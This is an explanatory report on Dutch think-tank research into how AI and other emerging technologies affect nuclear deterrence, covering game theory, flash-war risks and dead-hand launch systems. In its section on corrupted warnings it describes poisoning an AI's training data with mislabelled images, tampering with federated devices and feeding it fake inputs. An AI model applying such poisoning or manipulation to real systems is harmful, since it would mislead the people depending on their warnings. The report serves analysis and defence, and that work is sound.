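# The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies on AI, emerging technology and deterrence

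## The institute, the 2020 book and the theory of deterrence

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) is a Dutch research institute that advises governments, international organisations and companies on security. Part of its work is on deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to act by convincing it that it would lose more than it would gain. Its researchers examine how new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), affect deterrence between nuclear-armed states.

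Rob de Wijk founded HCSS in 2007. The institute puts its staff at around 30, but *Annual Report 2025* (Willemsen, 2025) reports more than 100 publications for the year, on subjects including raw materials and food, so deterrence is only part of its work. HCSS also ran the secretariat of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international body whose report the Dutch prime minister presented at the United Nations in 2025. The commission's recommendations are not those of the institute.

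HCSS calls its research independent and is funded by contracts, grants and its own projects. Its recent work on technology and nuclear stability falls under a contract called PROGRESS. According to HCSS's *Trending Topic*, the Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence use this contract to have HCSS and the Clingendael Institute, another Dutch think tank, track changes in the international order and the risks they pose to the Netherlands. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto wrote *Deterring or Spiralling* (2025) under the contract. They state at the front that the opinions are theirs alone and that the study should not be read as an endorsement by the ministries. Both the disclaimer and the arrangement are standard, but the arrangement means that the government commissioning advice on, for example, arms control with China would also have to act on it.

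The institute's programme on the subject is called Strategic Stability: Deterrence and Arms Control. Deterrence raises the costs and risks of an unwanted act, while arms control is meant to find a level of cost and risk that both adversaries can accept. HCSS treats the two as complementary because threats without agreements invite arms races, and cooperation needs the security that credible threats provide. The 2025 study therefore begins with missiles and ends with advice on talking to Beijing. Of the five recent studies listed under the programme, it is the only one mainly about technology. The others deal with Europe's options if American protection weakens, the wording of warnings, and how Western officials misjudged Russia and their own priorities before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

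### How deterrence works

Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy at King's College London, sets out the basic theory in the introduction to Osinga and Sweijs's *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2021), which HCSS helped to produce. A deters B by convincing B that it would probably lose more than it could gain by taking some step. B's reading of the threat matters as much as A's intention, so a sincere threat still fails if B dismisses it. A may also notice B's preparations too late, in which case B holds the new position and deters A from taking it back.

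Successful deterrence leaves almost no evidence, because if B does nothing, the threat may have worked or B may never have meant to act. This problem is worst with nuclear weapons, and Ellison and colleagues concede that their own subject lacks a large body of evidence.

There are two ways to change B's calculation. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, while deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. In Cold War Europe, American nuclear weapons provided the threat of punishment, and an army able to stop a Soviet invasion would have provided denial. Freedman explains the weakness of each. The nuclear threat was hard to believe because an American president who carried it out would have put American cities at risk to save European ones. Conventional defence was easier to believe but expensive.

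Punishment also requires weapons that can survive an attack. In the mid-1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed that a well-designed first strike might destroy a country's nuclear forces before they could fire, leaving it unable to respond. The remedy was a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate. Submarines carrying ballistic missiles eventually provided it. Freedman adds that, since the 1970s, worry has grown that an attacker might instead target the leaders and communications that control the weapons.

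Ellison and colleagues list five ways a state can protect its ability to launch a second strike. It can build more weapons than an enemy could destroy in one attack, hide them, keep them moving, harden their silos, or delegate the authority to launch. None of these is perfect, and leaders dislike the vulnerability that remains, so many pursue damage limitation. They try to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do by destroying them, intercepting them or blocking the order to launch. These efforts look to the enemy like preparation for a first strike.

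This is the danger to strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear states have little incentive to strike first or to race for new arms. The 2025 study divides strategic stability into deterrence stability and crisis stability. Deterrence stability is the absence, in peacetime, of pressure to arm for a first strike or plan one. Crisis stability is the ability of nuclear states to get through a crisis without feeling forced to strike first.

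A small example with invented numbers shows where that feeling comes from. Two states have 100 missiles each, all in silos whose positions the other knows, and either could destroy 90 of the other's missiles in a surprise attack. The number of missiles the enemy can fire serves as a crude measure of harm. A state that strikes first faces the 10 that survive, while a state that waits faces none if the enemy holds back and 100 if it fires. If the probability that the enemy is about to fire is p, a state that waits faces 100p missiles on average, so striking first looks better once p rises above 0.1. In a quiet year nobody puts the chance that high. In a crisis, with forces on alert and an odd signal on a warning screen, it can easily reach one in ten, and each side knows that the other is making the same calculation.

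If each side instead moves 90 of its missiles to submarines that nobody can find, a surprise attack destroys nine of the ten left in silos. The enemy keeps 91, and on the same count striking first is the better choice only if p exceeds 0.91. A sensor that could find submarines would lower that threshold. So would a mistaken belief in such a sensor, because the threshold depends on how many missiles each side expects to lose. Ellison and colleagues describe another path to a first strike, in which a state may decide that its rival is buying new technology in order to strike first, and consider a preventive attack of its own.

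### The volume and its question

*Deterrence in the 21st Century* grew out of a workshop that its authors held at Breda Castle from 9 to 11 February 2020. It is the 2020 volume of the Netherlands Defence Academy's peer-reviewed yearbook and has 26 chapters and more than 500 pages. Its editors were Frans Osinga, an air commodore and professor at the Academy, and Tim Sweijs, the research director of HCSS, who was also a research fellow at the Academy.

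The book is a joint product, and outsiders wrote most of it. Apart from Sweijs, the only contributor who gives HCSS as an affiliation is Paul van Hooft, who also worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and whose chapter is about American nuclear protection of allies. The AI chapters come from outside the institute, and their arguments are not HCSS positions. Alex Wilner and Casey Babb, who ask how AI might change coercion, were at Carleton University in Ottawa. Roy Lindelauf, who returns to game theory in an age of algorithms, was at Delft University of Technology and the Academy.

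The editors took their question from a 2010 article by Jeffrey Knopf, who sorted research on deterrence into four waves. The first wave began after 1945, when researchers first tried to think through the atom bomb. In the second, in the late 1950s and the 1960s, researchers reasoned deductively, using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. The third wave took off in the 1970s. Its researchers tested the theory on historical cases and statistics and began to doubt that leaders calculate as rationally as they do in the models. In the fourth wave, after the Cold War, researchers turned to rogue states and, after September 2001, to terrorists.

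Osinga and Sweijs ask whether a fifth wave is emerging, though the question is not entirely open, since the preface presents the book as a contribution to a "nascent" fifth-wave literature. They had reason to think the field needed an update, because their other starting point, a 2012 survey by Patrick Morgan, described relations between the leading powers as fairly cooperative two years before Russia annexed Crimea.

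### Cross-domain deterrence

Apart from the editing, HCSS's main contribution is the chapter Sweijs wrote with Samuel Zilincik of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. It reviews the literature on cross-domain deterrence, the use of threats in one domain to prevent attacks in another. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) gives the plainest example, in which a state threatens to answer a cyber attack with economic sanctions or a military strike.

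Sweijs and Zilincik trace interest in the idea to two changes. Armed forces increasingly combine operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. States that want to avoid open war with a major power also harm it by other means, such as disinformation or sabotage, often hiding who is responsible.

Much of the literature is about how to make deterrence work under these conditions, not about revising the theory. The first problem is attribution, because a defender cannot threaten an attacker it cannot identify. Evidence about a cyber attack may take months to collect, and by then a response has lost much of its force. Sweijs and Zilincik think the obstacle is often political. The Obama administration, for example, knew who had meddled in the 2016 election but chose not to say so publicly for fear of escalation.

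Proportionality is harder to judge when a state retaliates in a different domain from the attack. Within one domain it can respond in kind, but nobody has agreed what sanctions or missile strikes would be proportionate to the theft of a database. Even a response in kind can have unequal effects. The United States depends on satellites more than China does, so if each lost one, the United States would suffer more, and this weakens its threat to retaliate in space.

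Signalling can backfire. A state that displays a cyber weapon to frighten an opponent also shows the opponent what to repair. If it moves missiles as a warning, the opponent may mistake this for the start of an attack. Sweijs and Zilincik collect many proposed remedies, including keeping enough cyber weapons to be able to reveal some, and announcing how well a state can trace attackers. Some experts recommend restraint to control escalation, while others recommend an early show of resolve. Sweijs and Zilincik leave this question to future research and practice.

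Other writers want to widen the theory. They count a society's resilience as a form of denial, because an attacker gains little if the damage doesn't last, and disgrace as a form of punishment. They also include entanglement, meaning economic ties so close that an attacker would hurt itself. A few would add rewards for good behaviour, which would stretch the concept to cover nearly every form of influence.

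By the chapter's own account, these ideas are only partly new. Deterrence has always crossed domains, and Glenn Snyder's 1961 definition already allowed for rewards as well as threats. Sweijs and Zilincik still find enough new practical and theoretical thinking to reject the charge that old ideas have merely been repackaged.

Michael Rühle, in a review for NATO Review that HCSS reprinted, called this chapter the centrepiece of the volume but objected that it gives no sign that any of the refinements works. He argued that states that wage such campaigns have proved fairly immune to countermeasures because they do not weigh costs and benefits as Western governments expect. He is right about the lack of evidence, since the chapter collects proposals without testing them. His complaint that it stretches deterrence to include persuasion is less fair. Sweijs and Zilincik attribute that broader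 definition to others, and they suggest using "dissuasion" for the wider idea, with deterrence as one part of it.

### The answer, and the reviews

In the concluding chapter, Sweijs and Osinga answer that a fifth wave is emerging but still at an early stage. They date it from 2010 and say its central question is how to deter "composite challenges", threats that combine many actors and many means, both military and civilian. Theorists and practitioners exchange ideas quickly in this wave, and they pay more attention than before to context and to how the target sees things.

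The label is loose. The preface and a table in the chapter assign game theory to the second wave, but the text a page before the table assigns it to the first. The editors also acknowledge that new studies seldom specify exactly who is deterring whom, and that few trace whether a signal reached its target and whether the target understood it. Without such tracing, nobody can say whether any of the proposed methods deters. The concept also keeps expanding, which makes it harder to test.

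Technology has a modest place in the book's account of the fifth wave. "Impact of novel technologies" comes last in the table's long list of features. The editors expect AI to have significant consequences but, writing around 2020, they call its military applications immature and the subject still a matter of speculation. They also warn that theorists who do not grasp the technical detail of newer domains will write theory that is "not only hollow but also meaningless". They name cyber and space, but the warning applies at least as well to AI.

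Reviewers liked the book as an introduction. Phillip Pattee of the US Army Command and General Staff College reviewed *NL ARMS Netherlands Annual Review of Military Studies 2020* in Strategic Studies Quarterly. He found no weak chapters and complained only about the length. He also praised the authors for making no policy recommendations, but Alexey Arbatov's chapter on nuclear arms control ends with a set of them, as the editors note. Rühle was more sceptical of individual chapters. One presents Dutch resistance to Russian disinformation about the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014 as successful deterrence. Rühle replied that seeing through one clumsy campaign does not deter the next.

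The most useful criticism came from Jan-Leendert Voetelink, a retired Dutch officer, in Militaire Spectator (2021). He found the book coherent and accessible, but noted that its chapters complement and never contradict one another, and he wondered why conflicting findings were missing. Some do appear within individual chapters. Stefan Soesanto and Max Smeets, for instance, describe a dispute over whether anyone can deter cyber attacks at all. Pattee's review does not mention AI, and Rühle and Voetelink each give it no more than a sentence or two.

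## Theoretical arguments: how AI could strengthen or weaken deterrence

In *New Technologies and Deterrence*, Wilner and Babb (2021) give the book's fullest discussion of AI. They ask how deterrence between states would change if armed forces used AI to read intelligence, advise commanders and control weapons. They call their chapter "structured speculation" because very few researchers had yet studied AI and deterrence together. The chapter came from a project funded by Canada's Department of National Defence.

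### How AI could help

Intelligence services collect more data than their analysts can read, so a warning may come too late. Software that sorted the data as it arrived would leave more time to respond. Wilner and Babb think this could lead to hyper-coercion, their term for the ability to foresee and forestall an adversary's next move. Suppose a state has always moved field hospitals towards a border two weeks before threatening its neighbour. A defender whose software detected the hospitals could send reinforcements before the threat came. If this happened often enough, the other state might conclude that surprise was no longer possible and stop trying.

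AI could also strengthen deterrence by denial. Faster and more accurate missile defences would stop more attacks, and software that monitors a computer network continuously would catch more intruders.

Some threats would become easier to believe. A government may hesitate to send a crew on a mission from which few would return, and its adversary knows this. If the aircraft has no crew, that reason for doubt disappears. The same goes for missions that last longer than people can stay awake.

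### Five ways it could go wrong

The same abilities could make deterrence fail, and Wilner and Babb describe five ways this might happen. One, which they take from workshops RAND held in 2017, is that a nuclear state could fear for its hidden weapons. If it believes a rival can find all its launchers, it may fire them early to avoid losing them, or build many more. Wilner and Babb thought finding every launcher was infeasible when they wrote, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) still lists this fear among the ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence.

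Wilner and Babb also see a danger that AI could favour offence, drawing on Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London. (Their chapter mistakenly calls him Keith Payne, who is an American nuclear strategist.) Payne expects speed, precision and better information to help attackers more than defenders. Wilner and Babb infer that states would depend more on deterrence by punishment, as they did in the Cold War.

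A war could also start by accident. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and drove down the American stock market within minutes. Two opposing military systems might react to each other in the same way after a small error, starting a "flash war" that neither government wanted. Wilner and Babb illustrate this with a short piece of fiction by Matthew Price and colleagues, in which the United States and China fight a two-hour war in about 2024. Officials in such a crisis would have little time and might accept the computer's advice. A flash war requires both sides to let machines fire without human approval. Some states already allow this in a limited way, since many warships have defences that shoot down incoming missiles automatically while a person supervises. The chapter gives no example of a state that allows it for weapons that could start a major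 war.

The speed of AI creates a separate problem even if nothing malfunctions. Once both sides use AI to plan, each side's plan goes out of date as soon as the other side's software reacts to it. Opportunities to strike become brief, so a commander who sees one has a reason to act immediately.

The last difficulty is showing rivals what an AI system can do. A state can parade or test a missile, and its rivals can count its ships, but it cannot display a computer program in the same way, and handing over the code would give the advantage away. A rival that underestimates the program may attack when a clearer signal would have deterred it.

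Wilner and Babb found no public evidence that any army had better AI than companies such as Google or China's SenseTime. If companies stay ahead, weaker states and armed groups can buy much of what stronger states have, and an early lead will not last. Cheap drones could also help the weaker side, because thousands attacking together might overwhelm a warship that could easily destroy any one of them.

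If some members of an alliance let machines choose targets and others refuse, the alliance may have to fight at the pace of its slowest member. An adversary could exploit these ethical limits by advertising that it has none, and Wilner and Babb suggest that some states might respond by keeping their own limits secret.

### Weak points in the argument

Wilner and Babb say that AI could improve denial, but also that drone swarms may favour punishment over denial. Both may be true of different weapons, but they offer no way to tell which effect would be larger. They also assume too quickly that what helps offence helps punishment. Punishment needs weapons that survive an attack, so if AI helps an attacker find launchers, it weakens punishment too. Their fear that AI could expose hidden launchers is therefore hard to reconcile with their expectation that states will return to punishment.

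Their claim about credible threats has a similar weakness, which they mention only in a footnote. They cite Gartzke (2019), who argues in *Blood and robots* that automated combat lowers the cost of fighting and so makes resolve harder to show. A state shows that it cares about the outcome by risking its soldiers, but if it risks only machines, it shows only that it can afford them. Removing the crew makes a threat easier to carry out, but the adversary learns less about how far the state would go if the fighting got worse.

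*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state may be able to signal resolve without a large sacrifice. The usual view is that a signal must involve sacrifice, because otherwise a state that would back down could copy it. In the paper's model, a state commits itself to a signalling rule before it knows how much it will care about a particular dispute. The rule fixes which visible action goes with each level of resolve, so even an action that requires little sacrifice can show how resolved the state is. The state remains free to fight or back down. The paper suggests that laws or automated algorithms could enforce such a rule. With an algorithm, the opponent would still have to believe that the software was following the rule, so the difficulty of showing what a program does would remain.

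Another footnote contains two more objections, citing Michael Horowitz, Caitlin Talmadge and others. Some critics find current AI too easy to fool and too poor at explaining its results. Others doubt that new technology necessarily leads to escalation. The chapter doesn't answer this second objection, which is the more serious one. If governments escalate for political reasons and then use whatever weapons they have, AI matters much less than the five dangers suggest.

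### Jaywalkers and border guards

Wilner and Babb acknowledge that there has been very little empirical work on AI and deterrence. Their most striking figure comes from Ji'nan in eastern China, where they write that facial recognition cameras, which photograph people crossing on a red light, reduced jaywalking in the city by 90%. Their source, Han's *AI Photographs Chinese Jaywalkers; Shames Them on Public Screens* (2018), only quotes a traffic officer who said that cases at one intersection had fallen from 200 to 20 a day. AFP (2017) carried the same quotation in June 2017, and the city had introduced the system only that May, according to Global Voices' *Chinese Cities Are Shaming Jaywalkers With Facial Recognition Software* (2017).

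The figure is therefore a police claim about one junction after a few weeks. It doesn't show whether people crossed illegally elsewhere. Offenders also faced fines, a safety course and having their faces shown on a public screen, so the cameras were only part of the deterrent. At best the case supports the old criminological finding that people obey a rule when they expect the police to catch them. But states have no police force above them, and they can hide from cameras or attack them.

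The other evidence comes from European border control. In 2019 an EU project tested a computer-generated guard at crossings in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. The guard questioned travellers while software scanned their faces for tiny signs of stress. *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021) reports what border security experts told Wilner's team in early 2020, along with the views of other specialists. An official at the European border agency pointed out that no agency reveals how it detects people, so a smuggler caught at the border cannot tell whether AI or bad luck was responsible. A former adviser to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, warned that revealing more would mean "educating the adversary".

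Smugglers were already adapting to the AI that European authorities used to intercept boats in the Mediterranean, sending out false mobile phone data to mislead it. Wilner and colleagues say this can be called a success, because it takes the smugglers effort, or a failure, because they become more skilled. If either result can count as deterrence, the interviews cannot establish that AI deterred anyone. They are better evidence on signalling, because people who run such systems independently described the same difficulty with it.

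Research on cyber deterrence suggests that these questions can stay open for decades. In *Cyber Deterrence*, Soesanto and Smeets (2021) describe war games that RAND ran for the Pentagon in 1995, in which participants already raised the problems of attribution and proportionality. Researchers still disagreed 25 years later. By Soesanto and Smeets's rough count, publications on the subject peaked at 480 in 2016 and then declined. Some American strategists gave up on deterring most cyber attacks and recommended "persistent engagement", which means opposing hackers continuously instead of threatening to respond. Cyber researchers could draw on real attacks, such as the one on Estonia in 2007, while Wilner and Babb had no comparable case of AI in a crisis between states.

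### Lindelauf and the game of chicken

With so few cases, researchers can reason from a model instead. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Algorithmic Age*, Lindelauf (2021) defends game theory as a protection against human error, because people misjudge risks in predictable ways and using a formal model forces them to state their assumptions.

Lindelauf illustrates a nuclear crisis with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He only ranks the outcomes, and the payoffs in the table are invented. The table shows one driver's payoffs, and the other driver's are the same with the roles reversed.

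| | Other driver swerves | Other driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver swerves** | 0 | −1 |
| **Driver drives on** | 1 | −10 |

A driver does better by driving on if the other is certain to swerve (a payoff of 1 rather than 0), and by swerving if the other is certain to drive on (−1 rather than −10). The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which only one driver swerves, but the payoffs don't determine which driver it will be.

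In another solution, both drivers choose at random. Let q be the probability that the other driver drives on. Swerving then yields −q on average, and driving on yields (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q. The two are equal when q is 0.1, so each driver drives on one time in ten and they collide one time in a hundred. If a collision yields −100 instead of −10, q falls to 0.01, and they collide one time in 10,000. Making a collision worse lowers its probability, but never to zero.

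Lindelauf considers the game too simple to represent a real crisis. The drivers have only two options, choose once and in advance, and know each other's payoffs exactly. He also treats driving on as a nuclear attack, which fits poorly because a state gains nothing by attacking another that can retaliate. Driving on makes more sense as a refusal to back down.

Later models relax these limits by letting players move repeatedly or keep secrets. Lindelauf cites a result by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler on repeated games in which one player knows something the other does not. The informed player can profit from the secret only by revealing some of it, and usually does best by not revealing all of it. Deciding how much of an AI capability to reveal is a similar problem, though neither Lindelauf's chapter nor the one by Wilner and colleagues makes the connection. Anthony Finkelstein, then Britain's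 chief scientific adviser for national security, gave Wilner and colleagues much the same advice when he said that adversaries should know that a system exists but not how it works.

The game of chicken also explains why a government might want to automate a threat. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea on 800 British adults. In its scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. Half the respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, and the other half read that a computer would launch automatically. Those who read about the computer put the chance of a nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points higher on average, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Russia's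 red line, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

The effect is less certain than it looks from these numbers. Schwartz and Horowitz ran two more surveys with less pointed wording, one of 117 members of parliament, and call the evidence across all three "somewhat inconsistent". Their scenario also states that Western intelligence has confirmed the automatic system is on. A real government would have to persuade its enemy of that, and the enemy might suspect a hidden off switch.

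Critics of game theory object that leaders do not behave as the models predict. Lindelauf replies that the models are meant to show what leaders should do, not to describe what they actually do. This is a fair answer for decisions that depend on nobody else, but in deterrence the best move depends on what the opponent will do, so good advice requires an accurate description of the opponent. Advice based on a model that assumes a calm, calculating enemy could be disastrous if the enemy is frightened.

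He also argues that algorithms will take a growing part in nuclear decisions, and that many of them use game theory directly. If software chooses moves by calculating payoffs, the theory does begin to describe what the players do. Planners could use game theory to rank targets when weapons are scarce. Designers could use it to train weapons that must operate alone for long periods, such as Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone. It could also help defend nuclear computer networks, for example against an attacker who inserts false examples into a system's training data.

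This holds only for software that works from a payoff table, and a person still has to set the payoffs. General-purpose language models do not work this way. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), researchers had such models play out nuclear crises, and nuclear threats rarely deterred.

### What has changed since 2020

Wilner and Babb were right that companies would lead AI innovation. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, still finds most innovation in the private sector, and adds that a government's plans for deterrence will depend on firms whose interests may differ from its own. Wilner and Babb's description of the technology is more dated. They mainly had in mind software that finds patterns in data, while Lonergan concentrates on generative AI, including commercial language models that can recommend a course of action or play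 the enemy in a planning exercise. They also placed fully autonomous weapons mostly in the near future, but Lonergan writes that drones can already evade countermeasures and close in on targets by themselves.

The moral divide over AI is less simple than Wilner and Babb expected, at least for nuclear weapons. They thought China and Russia might be more willing than Western states to delegate decisions to AI, but all five permanent members of the UN Security Council endorse human control of nuclear weapons, though they differ on how far AI may assist with warning and advice. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, notes that Russian officials and experts also broadly favour human control, though they still debate automating parts of early warning and command.

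Lonergan doubts that AI will have any single effect on deterrence, because both terms cover too many things. For example, an autonomous response may make a threat more believable, but deterrence also requires reassurance, meaning that the adversary must believe it will be safe if it complies. An owner who cannot stop the system cannot provide that reassurance. This is a strong objection to making threats believable by giving up control, and Wilner and Babb largely overlook it.

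The effect of prediction is just as uncertain. Better information should prevent misjudgements if the software is reliable. But Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND report that raised the fear of AI finding hidden launchers, has since argued that AI may help deception more than detection and act as a "fog of war machine". If so, hyper-coercion would be harder to achieve, and the launchers would be safer. Lonergan's essay has no new data either, but it improves on the chapter by separating the uses of AI and proposing questions that researchers could test, such as when AI helps denial more than punishment.

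Zatsepina points to a difference in meaning that better software may not resolve. The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence means threatening a response, while the Russian idea includes acting early to stop an opponent and keeping the opponent unsure about when Russia would escalate. A Western system built on the Western meaning could mistake a Russian move meant to restrain an opponent for the start of an attack. With hyper-coercion, an adversary could make the same mistake about the defender, because a defender who acts on a prediction moves before the adversary has done anything.

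Western analysts already make such mistakes. Many assumed that Russia planned to exploit an American shortage of low-yield nuclear weapons, but Zatsepina, citing Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, reports that Russian strategy does not rest on that idea. Software trained on the analysts' reports could repeat the error faster and with more apparent authority. Russian military thinkers also have a tradition of "reflexive control", feeding an opponent information that leads it to choose what Russia wants. A prediction system would be an obvious target, as the smugglers' false phone data showed on a small scale.

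Zatsepina works from doctrine and official statements and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces, so the danger remains a plausible inference. The article goes too far in concluding that AI's stabilising uses all depend on conditions such as mutual trust and agreed rules. Some do, such as helping to verify arms control, but a more reliable early-warning system would reduce false alarms for the state that owns it even if its rival did not trust the system.

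## Desk research and an expert survey: which technologies threaten nuclear stability

Scholars such as Wilner and Babb explain how AI might upset deterrence, but governments also have to decide which technology to worry about first. To help with that decision, HCSS researchers have compared AI with hypersonic missiles, cyber weapons and other new technologies.

### Ten technologies scored for arms control

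Van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs (2022), in *Shifting sands of strategic stability*, scored ten weapon technologies to find out where arms control might work. They rated each one low, medium or high on how easily a state could produce it, how likely it was to spread, how easily armed forces could deploy it, and how easily they could then use it. They based the scores on desk research, interviews and team discussions, and an outside expert reviewed the results.

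AI scored low for production, medium for spread and deployment, and low for use. The team considered only applications that could affect nuclear stability, such as tracking submarines. Producing these takes scarce engineers, extensive military data and advanced chips, whose factories cost between $7 billion and $14 billion each. Testing is also hard because armed forces cannot easily simulate an enemy who is trying to fool the software. Use scored low because AI raises legal and ethical objections and would disrupt military organisations.

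Treaties that cap numbers do not suit a technology that is mostly code, so van Hooft and colleagues proposed other measures, many of them rules of conduct. States would keep humans involved in decisions, cross-check what their systems report, and separate early warning from command and control. They would also keep AI-enabled weapons at lower levels of alert to prevent two automated forces from setting each other off, as trading programs did in the flash crash.

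The scoring treats AI as a separate technology, although it is also a component of others on the list. Remote sensing scored high for ease of use, and the team worried about it partly because AI could help sensors find hidden launchers. The same ability is therefore rated hard to use under AI and easy to use under remote sensing.

### Damage limitation

Ellison and colleagues narrowed the list to five technologies in 2025: hypersonic missiles (which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound), cyber weapons, directed energy weapons such as lasers, space systems, and AI. They write that the debate is often "both alarmist and unspecific", and complain that visions of machines launching missiles by themselves obscure how technology could actually undermine stability.

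The study starts from damage limitation, a strategy with three methods: destroying the enemy's weapons, intercepting them and blocking the launch order. The most advanced armed forces increasingly combine these methods. The strategy appeals to leaders because it is hard to persuade the public that being vulnerable makes war less likely. Critics reply that it would not work, because the enemy's submarines would remain even if an attack destroyed every silo and airfield. The newest Chinese submarine missile can carry a warhead of 250 to 1,000 kilotons, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

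Damage limitation also provokes countermeasures. A state that fears for its missiles builds more of them or makes them harder to intercept, and its rival responds. The United States and the Soviet Union slowed this cycle in 1972 with a treaty restricting missile defences, but the Bush administration announced in December 2001 that it would withdraw. Ellison and colleagues expected the second Trump administration to favour damage limitation, and it soon proposed Golden Dome, a missile shield that would rely heavily on interceptors in space. In an article summarised by Willemsen, HCSS adviser Patrick Bolder warns that the shield could destabilise nuclear deterrence.

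### AI's part in a first strike

Ellison and colleagues examine three ways technology could affect stability: by enabling a first strike, disrupting command and control, or protecting a second strike.

For a first strike, an attacker must find the enemy's weapons, including mobile and hidden ones, and destroy nearly all of them before they can fire. AI could recognise launchers in drone images, alert commanders when they move, and adjust a missile's course in flight. But a program trained on how Russia prepares for war may misread China or North Korea.

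The study contradicts itself on submarines. In the section on AI, Ellison and colleagues write that new sensors let adversaries track submarines in real time. Elsewhere they write that submarines are much harder to find than other launchers and that a surprise attack on a major power is unlikely to succeed. The cautious passages are more convincing, because a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities, so a disarming strike requires almost perfect information. An attacker with a 90% chance of finding each of ten submarines, independently of the others, would find all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10).

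However, a first strike need not be nuclear. The introduction to a scholarly roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, raises the possibility that new technologies could achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, and Ellison and colleagues accept this possibility. A non-nuclear option would make an attack easier to contemplate, though the attacker would still have to find the submarines.

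Ellison and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about AI may do more harm than AI's actual capabilities, and they suspect that some of the fear has little basis. They find it plausible that technology companies hoping to sell AI to the Pentagon have helped to inflate the threat, as Michael Brenes and William Hartung argue. In several private sessions, senior American officials working on defence and export controls could not name a specific Chinese military AI programme that was feeding their concerns about stability. This anecdote is a useful warning but weak evidence, because officials may know of programmes they cannot discuss and the study does not report how many took part.

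### Corrupted warnings

The second pathway involves nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links a state uses to detect an attack and order a launch. AI in NC3 could mislead the state that uses it.

If a state trains software to spot mobile missile launchers, an enemy could slip wrongly labelled images into the training data so that the software learns to mistake a launcher for a lorry. If the software learns from many separate devices, the enemy could tamper with some of them and corrupt the combined result. With enough access, the enemy could replace the whole model with its own. It could also leave the software alone and feed it fake satellite images or radio signals.

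Software can fail even without enemy interference. Ellison and colleagues cite NATO researchers who described image recognition mistaking tanks for cars and missing tents, and basic camouflage fooling advanced infrared sensors. In a warning system, an error could hide a real attack or report one that is not happening. A false alarm is more frightening in a crisis, when officials have only minutes to check it.

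Automated cyber defence adds another risk. A program that detects an intruder might counterattack within milliseconds and hit a computer in the enemy's nuclear command. The enemy would probably take this for the start of a first strike. Programmers can disable such counterattacks, but only in their own country's software.

The evidence for this pathway comes mostly from cyber operations without AI. Ellison and colleagues list nine suspected attempts to spy on or sabotage nuclear sites and organisations connected with them. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, is the only one they say caused physical damage. They also attribute a series of North Korean missile failures in 2016 largely to an American sabotage programme that had begun years earlier. These cases show that states try to interfere with one another's nuclear programmes, but none shows AI misleading a nuclear warning system.

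### The dead hand

AI could also help a state protect its ability to retaliate, for instance by concealing its forces or taking over part of the decision to launch. One such use is a dead hand, a system that would automatically order or enable retaliation if the leadership were destroyed. Ellison and colleagues consider this "by far the most destabilising" use of AI.

The Soviet Union built something close to it, called Perimeter. They quote a 2009 account in the magazine Wired, which they credit to Valery Yarynych, one of the designers. By that account a senior official had to switch Perimeter on in a crisis. It then worked through a series of conditions:

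1. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors looked for signs that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil.
2. If they found such signs, the system checked whether any links to the war room of the General Staff still worked.
3. If a link worked, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system assumed that officials who could order retaliation were alive. It shut down.
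4. If the links were dead, it immediately gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker.

A command rocket would then fly across the country, transmitting launch codes to the missiles below. Ellison and colleagues say it remains unclear what fires the rocket and whether anyone can stop the signal once it is sent. The system they describe does not require AI, and the launch still depends on a person as well as the sensors, although that person would not normally have the authority to launch.

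They then sketch how another state might build a dead hand. It would check whether there are signs of a nuclear attack, whether communications with command systems still work, and whether political leaders have been in touch. This version leaves out two important safeguards, the switch that keeps the system from acting in peacetime and the waiting period that gives a false alarm time to become obvious.

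Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs a dead hand of its own. Their proposed system would detect an attack faster than the present one, and the president could direct the response or let it carry out options chosen beforehand. Ellison and colleagues see no clear reason why this would deter more than a declared policy of launch on warning, under which a state fires when its sensors report incoming missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiment does not resolve this question, because it compared an automatic launch with a decision by Putin.

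The study does not address a better argument for the dead hand, which is that it could make a mistaken launch less likely, provided the system itself does not fail. Launch on warning forces a leader to act within minutes on data that may be false. With a system like Perimeter, the leader can switch it on and wait for proof, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader's survival. Lowther and McGiffin's faster version would lose much of this advantage.

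Ellison and colleagues' political objection is stronger because it holds no matter how reliable the machine is. If an attack killed a president, the country would still have a lawful successor, who might prefer to end the war. An automatic response would take that choice away and could kill millions of people after the reason for threatening them had gone. The same objection applies to Perimeter, where the decision would pass to an officer in a bunker.

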